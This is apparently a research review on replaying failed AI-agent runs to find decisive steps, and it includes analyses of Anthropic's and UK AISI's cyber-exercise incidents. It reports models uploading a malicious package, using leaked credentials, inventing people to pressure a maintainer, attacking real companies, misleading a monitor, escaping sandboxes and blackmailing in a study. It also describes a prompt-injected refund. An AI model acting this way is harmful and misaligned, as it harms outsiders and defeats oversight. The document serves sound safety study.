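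Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, gave a coding agent real software faults to repair and selected 47 failed runs on tasks that it sometimes solved. They then restarted the agent from many points in each run, about 331 times per run, and recorded how often it succeeded. The success rates form a curve that starts at the agent's usual rate for the task and ends at zero. Their version of the decisive step is the one where the curve falls most.

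Four OpenAI models read the same transcripts and marked the first mistake. Only 7 of their 188 answers named the decisive step. At 66 percent of the steps they marked, the agent's chance of success did not fall. The two GPT-6 models also marked a mistake in 8 of 10 successful runs that the researchers had mixed in without telling them. A human with a background in software engineering marked a mistake in only one of the successful runs. The researchers could check 10 of the steps this person labeled, and at 5 of them the agent's chance of success did not fall.

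Despite these results, the labels may still be correct under the Who&When definition. The curve measures what this agent would usually do next, while the definition depends on what a correct action would have achieved. Suppose that by step 20 the agent is certain to misread an error message, and that a correct reading would have saved the run. Its chance of success is already zero before the misreading, so the curve stays flat there. A model that marks the misreading has found a but-for cause that Shen and colleagues' method cannot detect.

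The curve is more useful to a developer who wants to know when to abandon a run and start again. Shen and colleagues calculated that restarting at the point the curve indicates would raise the agent's expected success rate from 44 percent to 57 percent, while restarting at the step a model had marked would lower it by 3 to 8 points.

### How Causal Agent Replay intervenes

*Causal Agent Replay* describes a wider set of interventions for testing a step. It treats a run as a structural causal model. An investigator restores the exact state the agent acted from, makes one change, and lets the agent make all later decisions again.

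The main example is a customer-support agent that receives a message with a hidden instruction to ignore its rules and issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to grant the refund, issues it and writes a polite confirmation. The method allows five interventions.

| Intervention | What the investigator changes | Question about the refund |
|---|---|---|
| Resample | Nothing; the agent draws its action again | Would it usually have decided to pay? |
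| Force an action | The action itself | What would have followed if it had refused? |
| Replace an observation | The result a tool returned | Would a different order record have stopped it? |
| Edit the context | Anything the agent had read by then | Would it have paid without the hidden instruction? |
| Change the policy | The model that decides from this step on | Would another model have refused? |

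Editing the context and changing the policy come closest to testing whether a different design would have prevented the failure. Anthropic edited transcripts this way when investigating a real incident involving its model Claude Mythos 5. Resampling means returning a model to a recorded point and drawing its next output again. It leaves the design unchanged and measures how much the outcome depended on the agent's choice at that point.

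An investigator who edits an agent's context also has to decide whether to change its environment to match. Suppose an agent deletes a file by mistake. If the investigator removes the deletion from the transcript but leaves the file missing, the agent faces a situation that no real run could have produced. Pakhomov and Nijkamp point out that measuring the full effect of the mistake requires restoring the file too, or restarting from a point before the deletion.

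Because the agent's choices are random, one rerun shows little. After each intervention, the investigator runs the agent to the end many times, scores every outcome and calculates the failure rate with a confidence interval. The effect of a step is the difference between this rate and the recorded run's failure rate, which counts as 100 percent because that run failed.

This calculation can give large effects to steps that made no difference. Suppose the support agent's decision to refund goes wrong 40 percent of the time when repeated, and the earlier order lookup has no influence on it. Resampling the lookup also reruns every later step, including the decision, so the failure rate drops from 100 to 40 percent and the lookup appears to have an effect of 60 points. Resampling the decision itself gives the same 60 points. Resampling the confirmation gives zero, because the customer already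 has the money.

*Causal Agent Replay* chooses the latest step whose effect is still distinguishable from zero, which it calls the point of commitment. After that step, letting the agent decide again no longer prevents the failure. In the example, this method correctly identifies the decision to refund as the decisive step.

The rule works less well when a late step offers a slim chance of recovery. Suppose an agent misreads a file early in the run, and almost always succeeds when it reads it correctly. After the misreading, its last step still saves the run 10 percent of the time. With enough reruns, the investigator can distinguish that 10 percent from zero, so the rule selects the last step. A developer would learn more from the curve used by Shen and colleagues, in which the misreading causes most of the fall.

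The evidence for *Causal Agent Replay* is also limited. The method finds the right step in its published tests, but these use artificial causal models with known answers. It does not cover tools with real side effects, such as refunding a customer, because each replay would repeat them. Any test of an agent that acts on outside systems therefore needs substitutes for those systems, and the agent may behave differently if it detects them.

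### Dividing the blame between two steps

Some failures require two mistakes. Suppose the support agent approves a refund it should refuse, and a separate check misses the error. The company loses money only if both steps go wrong. If investigators resample either step, that step goes wrong 30 percent of the time, regardless of what happens at the other.

Resampling both steps gives a 0.3 × 0.3, or 9 percent, chance of failure. The two recorded mistakes therefore raised the chance of failure from 9 to 100 percent, a total effect of 0.91. Resampling only one step, with the other mistake kept as recorded, gives a 30 percent chance of failure, so the resampled step has an effect of 0.7. The same is true of the other step, and the two effects add up to 1.4, more than the total effect of 0.91.

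Shapley values, from cooperative game theory, divide the total without counting any of it twice. When both steps are resampled, the chance of failure is 0.09. Holding the approval at its recorded mistake raises the chance to 0.30, an increase of 0.21. Holding the check at its mistake as well raises it to 1, an increase of 0.70. In the reverse order, the check adds 0.21 and the approval adds 0.70. A step's Shapley value is its average increase over all possible orders, which for each step here is (0.21 + 0.70)/2, or 0.455. The two values add up to 0.91, the full increase from 0.09 to 1. *Causal Agent Replay* estimated these values by simulation and got 0.44 and 0.45, and roughly zero for a third step that had no effect.

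| How the effect is measured | Approval | Check | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resample one step and keep the other mistake | 0.70 | 0.70 | 1.40 |
| Resample a step and everything after it | 0.91 | 0.70 | 1.61 |
| Fall in the chance of success as the run unfolds | 0.21 | 0.70 | 0.91 |
| Shapley value | 0.455 | 0.455 | 0.91 |

The second row shows what *Causal Agent Replay* measures when it tests single steps. Shen and colleagues use the measure in the third row. Its values add up correctly, but it gives the check more than three quarters of the blame only because the check came second. If the check had come before the approval, the approval would have received the larger share.

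A Shapley value divides responsibility between causes, as the Miami jury did when it assigned 33 percent to Tesla. None of the figures in the table is the chance that fixing a step would have prevented the failure. Correcting either mistake would certainly have prevented it, because the failure required both. A developer who read 0.455 as the chance that a fix would work would therefore underestimate that chance by more than half.

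### Replacing the action with a better one

Other methods correct an action instead of resampling it, which is closer to the Who&When definition. DoVer, a debugging system for groups of agents, uses the log to form a hypothesis about where the run went wrong. It then edits the plan or message at that point and resumes the run from a saved checkpoint. If the edit helps, the hypothesis gains support.

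*AgenTracer* uses corrected replays and deliberately injected faults to produce labelled failures, then trains a small model on them. The model beat much larger commercial models on Who&When by up to 18 percent. Jin and colleagues list its reported step accuracy as 37 percent on the algorithm-generated runs. Xia and colleagues got only 2 to 12 percent on those runs when they applied the method to four other models. They argue that the method's replays can be unstable because changing one step also changes later prompts, tool results and how the agents coordinate. The trained model is not public, so outsiders can't easily test whether it would do better than those four.

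Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalFlow*, have a language model propose three small corrections for each step of a failed run. They count the step as responsible if at least one correction leads to success. They report repairing 555 of 1,299 failed runs, or 43 percent. But they reran the corrected steps only for the coding tasks, which account for 201 of the repairs. For the other 354, in mathematics and web research, a model predicted that the correction would have worked.

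A run can also succeed after an edit by luck, because unedited reruns sometimes succeed too. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested for this in ordinary conversations in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*. They chose 237 conversations in which a model did worse when given a task in instalments than when given it all at once. They replaced one of the model's earlier replies with "Acknowledged", replayed the user's later messages and let the model answer again. In 64 percent of the conversations, at least one such edit improved the final score.

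That figure overstates the effect of the edits. Li and colleagues selected conversations that had gone badly and tried about six edits in each, so some would probably have improved if rerun without any edit. To measure this, they replayed some conversations unedited with one of their five models, and editing still gave an additional gain. The replay was open-loop, with the same weakness as the recording from Tempe. The user's messages stayed the same whatever the model replied, although a real user might have responded differently to "Acknowledged".

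### Why the same input can give a different output

An unedited replay also shows how closely the researchers have reproduced the original run. Models that companies host for many customers often produce different outputs from the same input, even at temperature 0, the setting at which a model always selects the most probable next token instead of drawing one at random.

The cause is rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the result of a long sum can depend on the order of the additions. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 and 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) differ in the sixteenth decimal place. A model's calculations contain enormous numbers of such sums, and the server runs them for several customers' requests together. The number of requests in a batch can change how the server splits up the sums, so the same prompt can get slightly different scores at a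 busy time and a quiet one. If two tokens are almost tied, that difference is enough to change which one is chosen, and every later token then depends on a different text.

*Causal Agent Replay* recommends reporting how often a replayed agent takes the recorded action, rather than assuming that it will. Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent identical requests to a hosted model again, at a temperature of 1 and with the same seed (the number that starts a sequence of random numbers), and the model reproduced none of 4 answers. On a system they controlled, they reproduced all 34. The hosted sample is very small, and they could not establish whether the provider had used the seed.

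### Identical snapshots that miss the original run

The agent's surroundings can also differ in a replay. Pakhomov and Nijkamp took snapshots of 24 states in a simulated environment where tools failed at random, and restored each snapshot five times. The copies were identical byte for byte, and when started with the same seed, all five behaved identically in each of the 24 states. Someone who compared the copies only with one another would have concluded that the replay was exact.

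But the copies behaved differently from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5 percent of the time, and in 20 of the 24 when tools failed 20 percent of the time. The snapshots had omitted the program's position in its sequence of random numbers. Each copy started from the beginning of the sequence, while the original run had already used part of it, so different tool calls failed. When the researchers also saved and restored the position, the copies matched the original in all 24 states.

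The experiment used a script instead of a language model. The script carried out a known solution and retried whenever a tool failed, so the final grade never changed. The experiment therefore does not show how often such a mismatch would alter a model's behaviour. A language model might respond to an unexpected tool failure by trying something else, which could make the mismatch larger. Pakhomov and Nijkamp reviewed replay methods including DoVer, Who&When Pro and *Causal Agent Replay*, and found no measured rate of agreement with the original run in any of them.

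Shen and colleagues checked their replays more strictly than most. They repeated the recorded commands in a fresh copy of each environment and compared every output and changed file with the record, ignoring harmless differences such as timestamps. They dropped a run at the first mismatch, and 70 of 94 runs passed. The other 24 had printed values that changed with each execution. Dropping these runs makes the remaining results more reliable but may make them less representative, because failures that depended on timing or chance are more likely to be excluded.

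### What an operator has to record

A readable transcript is not enough to replay a failure, so developers who want to replay one have to prepare before it happens.

| What to keep | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| The exact text the model received at each step, including hidden instructions and descriptions of its tools | The replayed model decides from a different input |
| The model version, sampling settings and seed | The provider replaces the model, or nobody can repeat its draws |
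| What each tool received and what it returned | A fault in the software between model and tool looks like the model's mistake |
| Files, databases, running processes and the clock | The agent resumes in a world that its earlier actions did not produce |
| The position of every random-number sequence | Different tools fail, as in the 24 states |

A transcript normally shows the call a model wrote but not the call the tool received, so developers can easily miss a difference between the two. *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* (2026) examines failures in which software on the way to the tool may have altered the call. A language model that read the whole transcript attributed 97 of 102 failures to the agent's model, while the study's reference labels split them 56 to 46. Resampling also cannot find such a fault if it treats the call as a single step, because the alteration happens inside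 that step.

Saving all this does not guarantee that a restored copy will work. In a second environment, Pakhomov and Nijkamp copied saved database files back into place, but the program kept using the old databases in memory and gave no error message. They found the problem only by comparing the restored state with the saved one. An operator should run the same kind of check before an incident, while the original system is still available for comparison.

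An operator who uses a hosted model may not control the weights or the server. The best substitute for that control is to save every output the model produces. An investigator can then reproduce the run up to any point by feeding the saved outputs back in, and needs the live model only for what comes after. This works as long as the provider keeps the same version available.

### What the same luck would have produced

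Even a perfect replay may not establish whether a change would have prevented the failure in the original run. If an agent deletes a file in 40 percent of replays under its original instructions and 10 percent under new ones, the chance that the new instructions would have prevented the original deletion is again anywhere from 75 to 100 percent, because the replays don't show how the random draw that led to that deletion would have turned out under the new probabilities.

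Gumbel-max sampling is one way to answer this. The sampler adds a random bonus, drawn from a Gumbel distribution, to the logarithm of each possible token's probability and chooses the token with the highest total. Each token is then chosen with exactly the probability the model gave it. All the randomness in the choice comes from the bonuses, so an investigator can keep them, change the instructions and see which token is chosen. If nobody saved the bonuses, the investigator can draw sets of them that are consistent with the token the model actually chose, which is the abduction step in Pearl's method.

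Michael Oberst and David Sontag proposed this approach in 2019 for evaluating decisions such as medical treatments. Ivi Chatzi and colleagues later applied it to text from language models, and Ravfogel and colleagues used it to compare a model's original text with what an altered version of the model would have written.

For the choice between deleting a file and leaving it alone, Gumbel-max gives 75 percent, the lowest figure in the range. With two options, Gumbel-max is equivalent to assuming monotonicity. A rule under which the same random draw never leads to a deletion under both sets of instructions would give 100 percent.

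The choice of rule matters even more when there are three options. Suppose the agent can delete a file, overwrite it or ask the user first. The probabilities are 40, 30 and 30 percent under the original instructions, and 20, 30 and 50 percent under the new ones. In the recorded run, the agent deleted the file. Three rules lead to different conclusions about what the agent would have done in that run under the new instructions.

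| Rule for carrying over the luck | Deletes | Overwrites | Asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gumbel-max | 50% | 12.5% | 37.5% |
| One random number on a line | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Rule built to favour the new instructions | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The second rule draws a single number between 0 and 1. Under the original instructions, the agent deletes the file if the number is below 0.4, overwrites it if the number is from 0.4 to 0.7, and asks if it is higher. Under the new instructions, the dividing points are 0.2 and 0.5. Because the agent deleted the file in the recorded run, the number must have been below 0.4, so under the new instructions the agent would have either deleted or overwritten the file. The file would have survived only if the agent had asked, and the probability of that is 37.5 percent under Gumbel-max, zero under the second rule and 100 percent under the third. All three rules give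 the same probabilities for each action under each set of instructions, so replaying the agent under either set cannot distinguish them.

Oberst and Sontag defend Gumbel-max partly because it is stable, meaning that the outcome switches from one option to another only if the second has become more likely relative to the first. This excludes the third rule, which must turn some runs that ended in overwriting or asking into deletions, even though deletion has become less likely. But the single random number is also stable in this example, so we can't use stability to determine whether the user would have kept the file.

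An investigator with the original seed and sampling software could find out which rule the software used and rerun it with the same random numbers. That would give a definite answer, but perhaps not a useful one, because it can depend on the order in which the software lists the options, which has nothing to do with whether the new instructions are safer. For example, if the software lists "ask" before "overwrite", the single random number gives a 50 percent chance that the agent would have asked, instead of zero.

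Sharing random numbers is also harder in longer runs, because the two versions' texts no longer line up once they choose different tokens. The five-hundredth random draw might choose a file name in one version and a comma in the other, and there is no clear reason for both choices to use the same random number. *Causal Agent Replay* leaves this problem for future work.

The choice of rule hardly matters when a change almost eliminates the failure. If the agent never deletes the file under the new instructions, those instructions would have prevented the original deletion under any rule. A finite number of replays can't establish "never", but after 100 replays without a deletion, the true rate is probably below about 3 percent. If it is, and the original instructions lead to deletion 40 percent of the time, there is at least a 92 percent chance that the new instructions would have prevented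 the original deletion, provided that the replays match the original situation.

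## Claude Mythos 5's package upload: resampling from edited transcripts

Most of those replays involved benchmark tasks or artificial models. In September 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published replays of runs that had harmed outsiders. In the most serious run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package during a security exercise that was mistakenly connected to the internet, and 15 real systems installed it. To find out what would have stopped the model, Anthropic edited the record of the run and let the model continue from the edited version.

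### An exercise with a live connection

The exercise was a capture-the-flag challenge built by an outside firm, Irregular. The model had to break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of text. The prompt set no limits on where the model could search and told it that it had no internet access. It did have access, because of a configuration error that neither Anthropic nor Irregular had noticed. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) confirms that the company had deliberately switched off the model's usual safeguards against cyberattacks for the evaluation.

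Mythos 5 reached the internet about 30 actions into a run of nearly 1,900. By action 69 it had decided to publish a malicious package on PyPI, the main public repository for Python software, expecting the fictional company's systems to install it. It published the package around action 1,400, and PyPI removed it within an hour. Anthropic believes all 15 systems that installed the package belonged to security vendors that install new packages to check them. One vendor's system leaked its credentials, and the model used them to get into the vendor's live database.

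### The explanation Anthropic withdrew

Anthropic's first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026), described this incident and two similar ones as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". (A harness is the software that runs a model in a test.) It said the models attacked real systems mostly because they believed the systems were part of the exercise. This implies the counterfactual that Mythos 5 would not have uploaded the package if it had known that PyPI was real. The evidence was Mythos 5's written reasoning. Early in the run, the model wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", and then concluded that it was in a simulation.

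The explanation affects the remedy. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an essay from August 2026, argues that if a model does harm because it is confused, a simple filter that holds destructive commands for a person's approval should be enough. A model that does harm knowingly will look for a way around the filter.

In September, Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about the model's beliefs based only on what the model said it believed. It had since shown each tool result to fresh copies of Mythos 5, without the run's history. The copies judged 79 percent of the results to be signs of a real system. During the run, the model had clearly treated a result that way only three times, or about 1 percent of the time. The comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because the researchers asked the copies directly whether each result looked real, while the original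 model had to raise the question unprompted. Even so, the original model described the results as part of the simulation in 72 percent of cases.

The researchers also paused the run at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after it committed to the upload, as many as 88 percent of its answers acknowledged that they might. The share fell to about 15 percent by action 250 and was near zero when the model published the package. It then rose to about 40 percent when a compaction summary, the model's own summary of its earlier work, replaced the full history. The internet was real throughout the run, so the model's answers seem to have depended heavily on what was in its context.

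Anthropic also used a tool that turns the model's internal activity into sentences. For 44 of the 234 actions in which the model's reasoning called the environment simulated, the tool's output suggested that the environment was real. The company treats this as weak evidence, and research from its fellowship programme supports that caution. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) asked language models to predict whether an edit to a prompt would change another model's behaviour. Models that could use such tools predicted no better than models that only read the transcript. Karvonen and colleagues recommend checking causal claims by making the change and observing the result.

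### How the edits work

Anthropic's researchers cut the transcript at a chosen action, edit what the model has just seen, and resample what it does next, for one turn or several. They leave the rest of the history in place, including the prompt's false statement about internet access and any earlier misconduct by the model. They can't return PyPI and the vendors' servers to their earlier state, so in the longer replays another Claude model writes the tool results. A language model grades each replay on whether Mythos 5 still took the harmful action.

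The company warns that the inserted evidence and simulated results may differ from what the real environment would have produced. It also warns that a model may misbehave in a replay partly because it is continuing misbehaviour already in the history. A replay from action 67 can therefore test whether an edit would have stopped a run that was already going wrong, but not whether the run would have gone wrong if conditions had been different from the start.

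The researchers could not check every automated grade by hand, and they trust differences between conditions more than any single rate. For example, in replays of action 67, Mythos 5 took actions outside the exercise about 45 percent of the time in one experiment and went ahead about 77 percent of the time in another. The first experiment followed the model for five turns and the second for only one, so the graders were apparently counting different things.

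### Evidence that the internet was real

The main experiment started from action 58, when the model was still exploring the systems it could reach and had done nothing harmful, and from action 67, when it was about to commit to the upload. The researchers edited the tool results before each point, or inserted new ones, to make the internet look more clearly real or more clearly simulated, for example by adding genuine-looking or fake security certificates.

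At action 67, evidence that the system was real raised how often the model said the target might be real from about 11 percent of replays to 88 percent. But its actions did not change significantly. Whichever kind of evidence it saw, it acted outside the exercise in about 45 percent of replays from action 67 and in 74 to 89 percent from action 58. In one replay, it wrote that it might be looking at the real package index or a very complete simulation, and that it was "proceeding regardless".

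These results count against the July account, but a model that writes that a target might be real may still put the probability below one half. At the end of some replays, the researchers asked whether the model's actions might affect real people or systems. The model acknowledged that they might in 17 percent of answers with realistic evidence and 10 percent in unedited replays, though the error bars overlap. The edits changed what the model wrote about its surroundings much more than what it wrote about harm.

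A more explicit edit did stop the upload. When the researchers added one line to a tool result stating that the host was live on the public internet and not a replica, the model never pursued the upload by its original route, although in 22 percent of replays it looked for a simulated way to do it. The July account was therefore partly right, since the model did avoid a target it knew to be real. But it went ahead when there was only a serious possibility that the target was real, which is why Anthropic now calls its behaviour reckless.

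Ordinary servers don't carry a statement that they aren't replicas, so the blunt edit is more like an operator intervening than like better evidence that the model might have found itself.

Even an edit that left the rate unchanged might have prevented the decision in the original run. Under Tian and Pearl's bounds, if the rate stays at 45 percent, the chance that the edit would have prevented that decision could be anywhere from 0 to 100 percent. At action 58, where the rates were around 80 percent, the chance is at most 25 percent. A company choosing between designs can ignore this uncertainty, because a change that doesn't affect the failure rate is no use as a safeguard.

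It is harder to dismiss the effect of the prompt's statement that the model had no internet access. Every replay kept this statement, which was the strongest reason to think the internet was simulated. In *Why did my model do that?*, Aditya and Gerson found that stronger causes can hide the effect of a weaker one. They studied a model that often disclosed a company's role in surveillance when asked to improve an email to investors. Moving the surveillance from Myanmar to Sweden made no difference by itself, but it reduced the disclosures once they had also removed several stronger reasons for concern. Realistic evidence might likewise have affected Mythos 5 more if the prompt had not contradicted it. Anthropic suggested in July that telling the model it had internet access might have changed its behaviour, but its September assessment reports no test of this.

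### Reminders and permission

Instructions affected the model's behavior more than evidence did, at least briefly. The researchers inserted a message stating that only the systems named in the task were in scope and varied how recently the model had read it.

| Model turns between the reminder and the replayed action | Replays in which Mythos 5 stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
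| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

Anthropic suspects that the model's recent activity gives it a kind of momentum, and saw the same pattern in the other two incidents it studied in depth.

The 40 percent figure probably understates the chance that a reminder three turns earlier would have prevented the harmful action. The turns in between appear to come from the original run, which had no reminder. If so, the edited history shows a model that received the instruction and then failed to follow it three times. In a real run, the model could have stopped on the first turn after the reminder, and based on the table, it probably would have done so about 90 percent of the time. The lower figures apply to runs that continue past that turn. They still matter for long tasks, because an instruction at the beginning may have little influence hundreds of actions later.

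They also weaken another of Anthropic's July claims, that the model probably would not have gone onto the internet if the prompt had clearly explained which systems were in scope. Anthropic later built a simulated version of the exercise that stated the scope but had no solution within it. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 percent of runs. An automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour in those runs, so the original exercise might have gone better with a clear scope. Even so, the July claim no longer looks likely.

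For Claude Opus 4.7, permission mattered much more than realism. In a separate exercise, that model had attacked a real company whose name nearly matched its fictional target's. The model recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise. The researchers tried three edits.

| Edit to the transcript | Replays in which Opus 4.7 engaged with the real site | Replays in which it changed data, scanned the site or tried to bypass a login |
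|---|---|---|
| None | 69% | 21% |
| Record showing that the business was years old | 67% | 17% |
| Notice on the site forbidding access | 23% | 2% |
| Note from the operator forbidding access | 0% | 0% |

The percentages correspond to whole numbers of replays out of 48, so Anthropic probably ran 48 for each edit. If none of the 48 replays went ahead after the operator's note, the true rate is probably below about 6 percent. If the replays are faithful, the note would then have had at least a 90 percent chance of preventing the original attack. For the notice on the site, the minimum chance is about 67 percent.

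However, an operator who knew enough to forbid access to that company would also have known that the exercise was connected to the internet, and could have disconnected it. A general reminder about scope is a more useful design because an operator can write it without knowing what has gone wrong.

### A decision to stop that was partly luck

In the third incident, an internal research model roughly as capable as Mythos 5 seemed to correct itself. It lost contact with its assigned target and broke into an unrelated company's system. At action 1,238, it recognised the name of a real company, declared the system out of scope and stopped. In July, Anthropic gave this as one reason for "cautious optimism".

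When the researchers resampled from that point and let the model take up to ten more actions, it stopped in only 5.5 percent of replays. The original stop was more likely luck than a sign that the replays differed from the original run in some important way, because the original model stopped almost immediately, before simulated tool results could have made much difference.

The evidence of a real company still mattered, because the model never stopped when the researchers replaced the company's name with a fictional one. If it truly never stops without the real name, the name was a but-for cause of its original decision to stop, even though the model stops in only about one in 18 replays with the name present.

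Anthropic points out that a model with a small, independent chance of stopping at each step would probably stop eventually. At 5.5 percent per ten actions, the chance that it had stopped would reach 50 percent after about 120 actions. But if the model keeps relying on a conclusion it has already written down, it might continue indefinitely. Anthropic does not know which is more likely.

The researchers also inserted sentences into the model's reasoning. The model always stopped after a sentence stating that the environment was real and always continued after one stating that it was simulated. A neutral sentence raised the rate of stopping from 5.5 to 14 percent, which suggests that inserting text may have an effect regardless of its content.

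*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) gives another reason to be careful with such edits. The researchers tested four other models in a fictional scenario where the models often resorted to blackmail. Handwritten sentences meant to discourage blackmail had little effect. When the researchers resampled a model until it wrote a sentence with the intended meaning itself, the effect was much larger, and some of these sentences eliminated blackmail altogether. Anthropic's result shows that a handwritten sentence can also have a large effect, but not that the research model was likely to write such a sentence without help. This problem is less serious for edited tool results, which the model does not write.

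The researchers changed the research model's instructions to let it end the task without penalty if the environment had failed. It then gave up in every replay within four turns of discovering that its target was gone.

A fourth incident, which the company found in August, supports the same remedy without any replay. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to end the task, but the command to do so failed because of a configuration error. The model later broke into an outside system. It tried to give up seven more times during the run. A working command would almost certainly have prevented the attack, because the model had tried to end the task before the attack began.

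### Barriers outside the model

That claim is strong because it doesn't require predicting that the model would have decided differently. The preventive claims in Anthropic's assessment vary widely in how much they depend on such predictions.

| Proposed change | Evidence that it would have helped | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Isolating the exercise from the internet | The model would have had no open path to outside systems | Whether it would have broken through the barrier |
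| A classifier that ends the session | Results from running the classifier on the recorded transcripts | Whether the exercise could go ahead with it |
| A classifier that blocks single actions | Results on the recorded transcripts and a few replays | What the model would do after the first block |
| Clearer evidence or instructions | Replays from edited transcripts | Whether the replays match the real run |
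| A newer model | Replays and a simulated exercise | Whether the new model would behave the same way on the real internet |

The case for isolation resembles the case for a stronger bolt, because without an internet connection the package cannot reach PyPI, whatever the model believes or intends. A software barrier is less certain to hold. In an incident that Anthropic discusses for comparison, OpenAI's models escaped from an isolated test by exploiting a previously unknown vulnerability. In simulated coding tasks that required crossing a boundary to complete, Mythos 5 tried to cross it in 59 percent of runs. Isolation would have prevented the upload only if it had withstood similar attempts, but engineers can test a barrier by attacking it.

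The company's cyber classifiers, which detect requests for help with hacking, would also have prevented the upload. When the researchers ran the classifiers on the transcripts, the classifiers flagged every exercise within the first 7,000 tokens, while still processing the instructions. A single flag can end a session, so this conclusion does not depend on predicting what the model would have done next. But the classifiers would also have prevented the exercise itself, which is why the company does not use them in such tests. They would be a realistic remedy only if they could allow the intended hacking and block the rest.

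By contrast, the classifier in auto mode, a feature of Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, blocks individual actions, gives the agent a reason and lets it continue. It would have blocked 66 percent of Mythos 5's recorded actions, 55 percent of Opus 4.7's and 7 percent of the research model's. These figures come from open-loop replay. After the first block, a transcript no longer shows what the model would have done, just as the Tempe recording no longer shows what would have happened once the new software brakes. The model might give up, or it might find an action that the classifier allows.

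In a limited number of replays that Anthropic ran, Opus 4.7 generally stopped attacking the real company after a block, while Mythos 5 often tried a similar action and was blocked again. Anthropic thinks auto mode would have been broadly successful against Mythos 5, but acknowledges that it did not test how often the model would get through.

The researchers could run a cleaner test on a monitor that only reads transcripts, because its verdicts do not change the run. One such monitor, designed to catch sabotage and unusually reckless behaviour for later review, flagged about 1 percent of Mythos 5's actions. When the researchers removed the model's reasoning and left only the messages, commands and results, the figure rose to about 50 percent. The model's repeated statements that everything was simulated had apparently led the monitor to treat its actions as permitted. Anthropic reports that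 its newer live monitors reliably catch all these behaviours, but, like Uber with its revised software, it tested them on incidents it already knew about.

### Whether a newer model would have done better

Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic released after Mythos 5, allow a more direct comparison between designs. The researchers first placed them at decisive points in the old transcripts and sampled one turn. The table gives the approximate share of replays in which each model did not go ahead.

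| Decision in the original transcript | Original model | Opus 5 | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 commits to the upload | 23% | 100% | 85% |
| Research model turns to neighbouring systems | Near 0% | Near 0% | 75% |
| Opus 4.7 finds the real company | 17% | 48% | 82% |

Mythos 5.1 did better at all three points, but replacing the research model with Opus 5 would apparently have made no difference at that decision. At the later point where the research model had stopped, Opus 5 never stopped.

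The researchers chose these transcripts because the original models had behaved badly in them, so a replacement model would probably look better even if it were no safer overall. Several models older than Mythos 5 also did better than it did at action 67. But the replacements had to continue a history that they might never have produced, which could make them look worse. Anthropic therefore does not treat the single-turn results as a reliable guide to how the newer models would behave.

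The simulated exercise avoids both problems by starting each model from the beginning. A run counted as a failure if the model took at least one severely harmful action, such as planting malicious software, deceiving a person or breaking into someone else's system. Mythos 5 failed in roughly 80 percent of runs and the two newer models in roughly 30 percent. Tian and Pearl's bounds therefore put the probability that a newer model would have prevented a given failure by Mythos 5 between about 62 and 88 percent.

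The exact rates were 82 percent for Mythos 5, 31 percent for Opus 5 and 33 percent for Mythos 5.1. These rates give ranges of 62 to 84 percent for Opus 5 and 60 to 82 percent for Mythos 5.1. If each rate comes from 150 runs, chance could move either end of these ranges by about ten points.

These ranges all assume that the simulation is faithful enough to stand in for the original exercise. They would apply to the actual upload only if it were like a failure drawn at random from the simulated runs. If the newer model's failure rate in the real situation were 60 percent instead of 30, and Mythos 5's were still 80, the range would be 25 to 50 percent. If the newer model's rate were 5 percent, the minimum would be about 94 percent.

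The real rates likely differed from the simulated ones. Anthropic thinks the simulated rates are probably higher than a fixed environment would produce, because the automated tester adapts its behaviour to draw out misconduct. The simulated task also had a stated scope, which the original lacked, and the simulated rates included several kinds of harm besides publishing a package.

In every simulated run with a severely harmful action, the model had correctly stated that at least part of the situation was fake. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 reached that conclusion less often than Mythos 5, and when they did reach it, they were less likely to do severe harm. But Anthropic has no comparable failure rate for any of the three models in exercises where that conclusion is wrong, as it was when Mythos 5 uploaded the package.

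## The UK AI Security Institute incident: replays that models may recognise as simulations

Claude Mythos 5 also attacked outsiders in July 2026, while the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, was testing its hacking ability. AISI and Anthropic each investigated by replaying the worst run with a simulated internet. The simulation avoids further harm, but a model may notice that the internet is simulated or that someone is testing its behaviour, and noticing either can change what it does.

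### Nineteen actions in ten runs

The test was a capture-the-flag exercise like the one that led to the package upload, except that AISI had deliberately connected this one to the internet. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, the institute carried out 122 runs of seven models on two simulated networks. On 28 July, its security team noticed data leaving through an anonymity network, and staff stopped every run within about an hour. They then reviewed all 122 runs and found that models had taken 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations across 10 of them. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

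In the most serious run, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project unrelated to the exercise. It invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer, the developer who decides which changes to accept. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

Because these were live runs, their failure rates don't depend on a simulated internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports nine bad runs out of 43 for Mythos 5, or 21 percent. Sol had one in 35, or 3 percent. If both models faced the same mix of networks and instructions, Tian and Pearl's lower bound gives at least an 86 percent chance that using Sol instead would have prevented a given failure by Mythos 5. With one more bad run by Sol, the bound would have been 73 percent.

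The runs also affected one another. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. Stopping the first agent might therefore also have prevented some of the later agents' actions. A comparison of failure rates leaves out this effect because it treats each run as separate.

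### How much the faulty instructions explain

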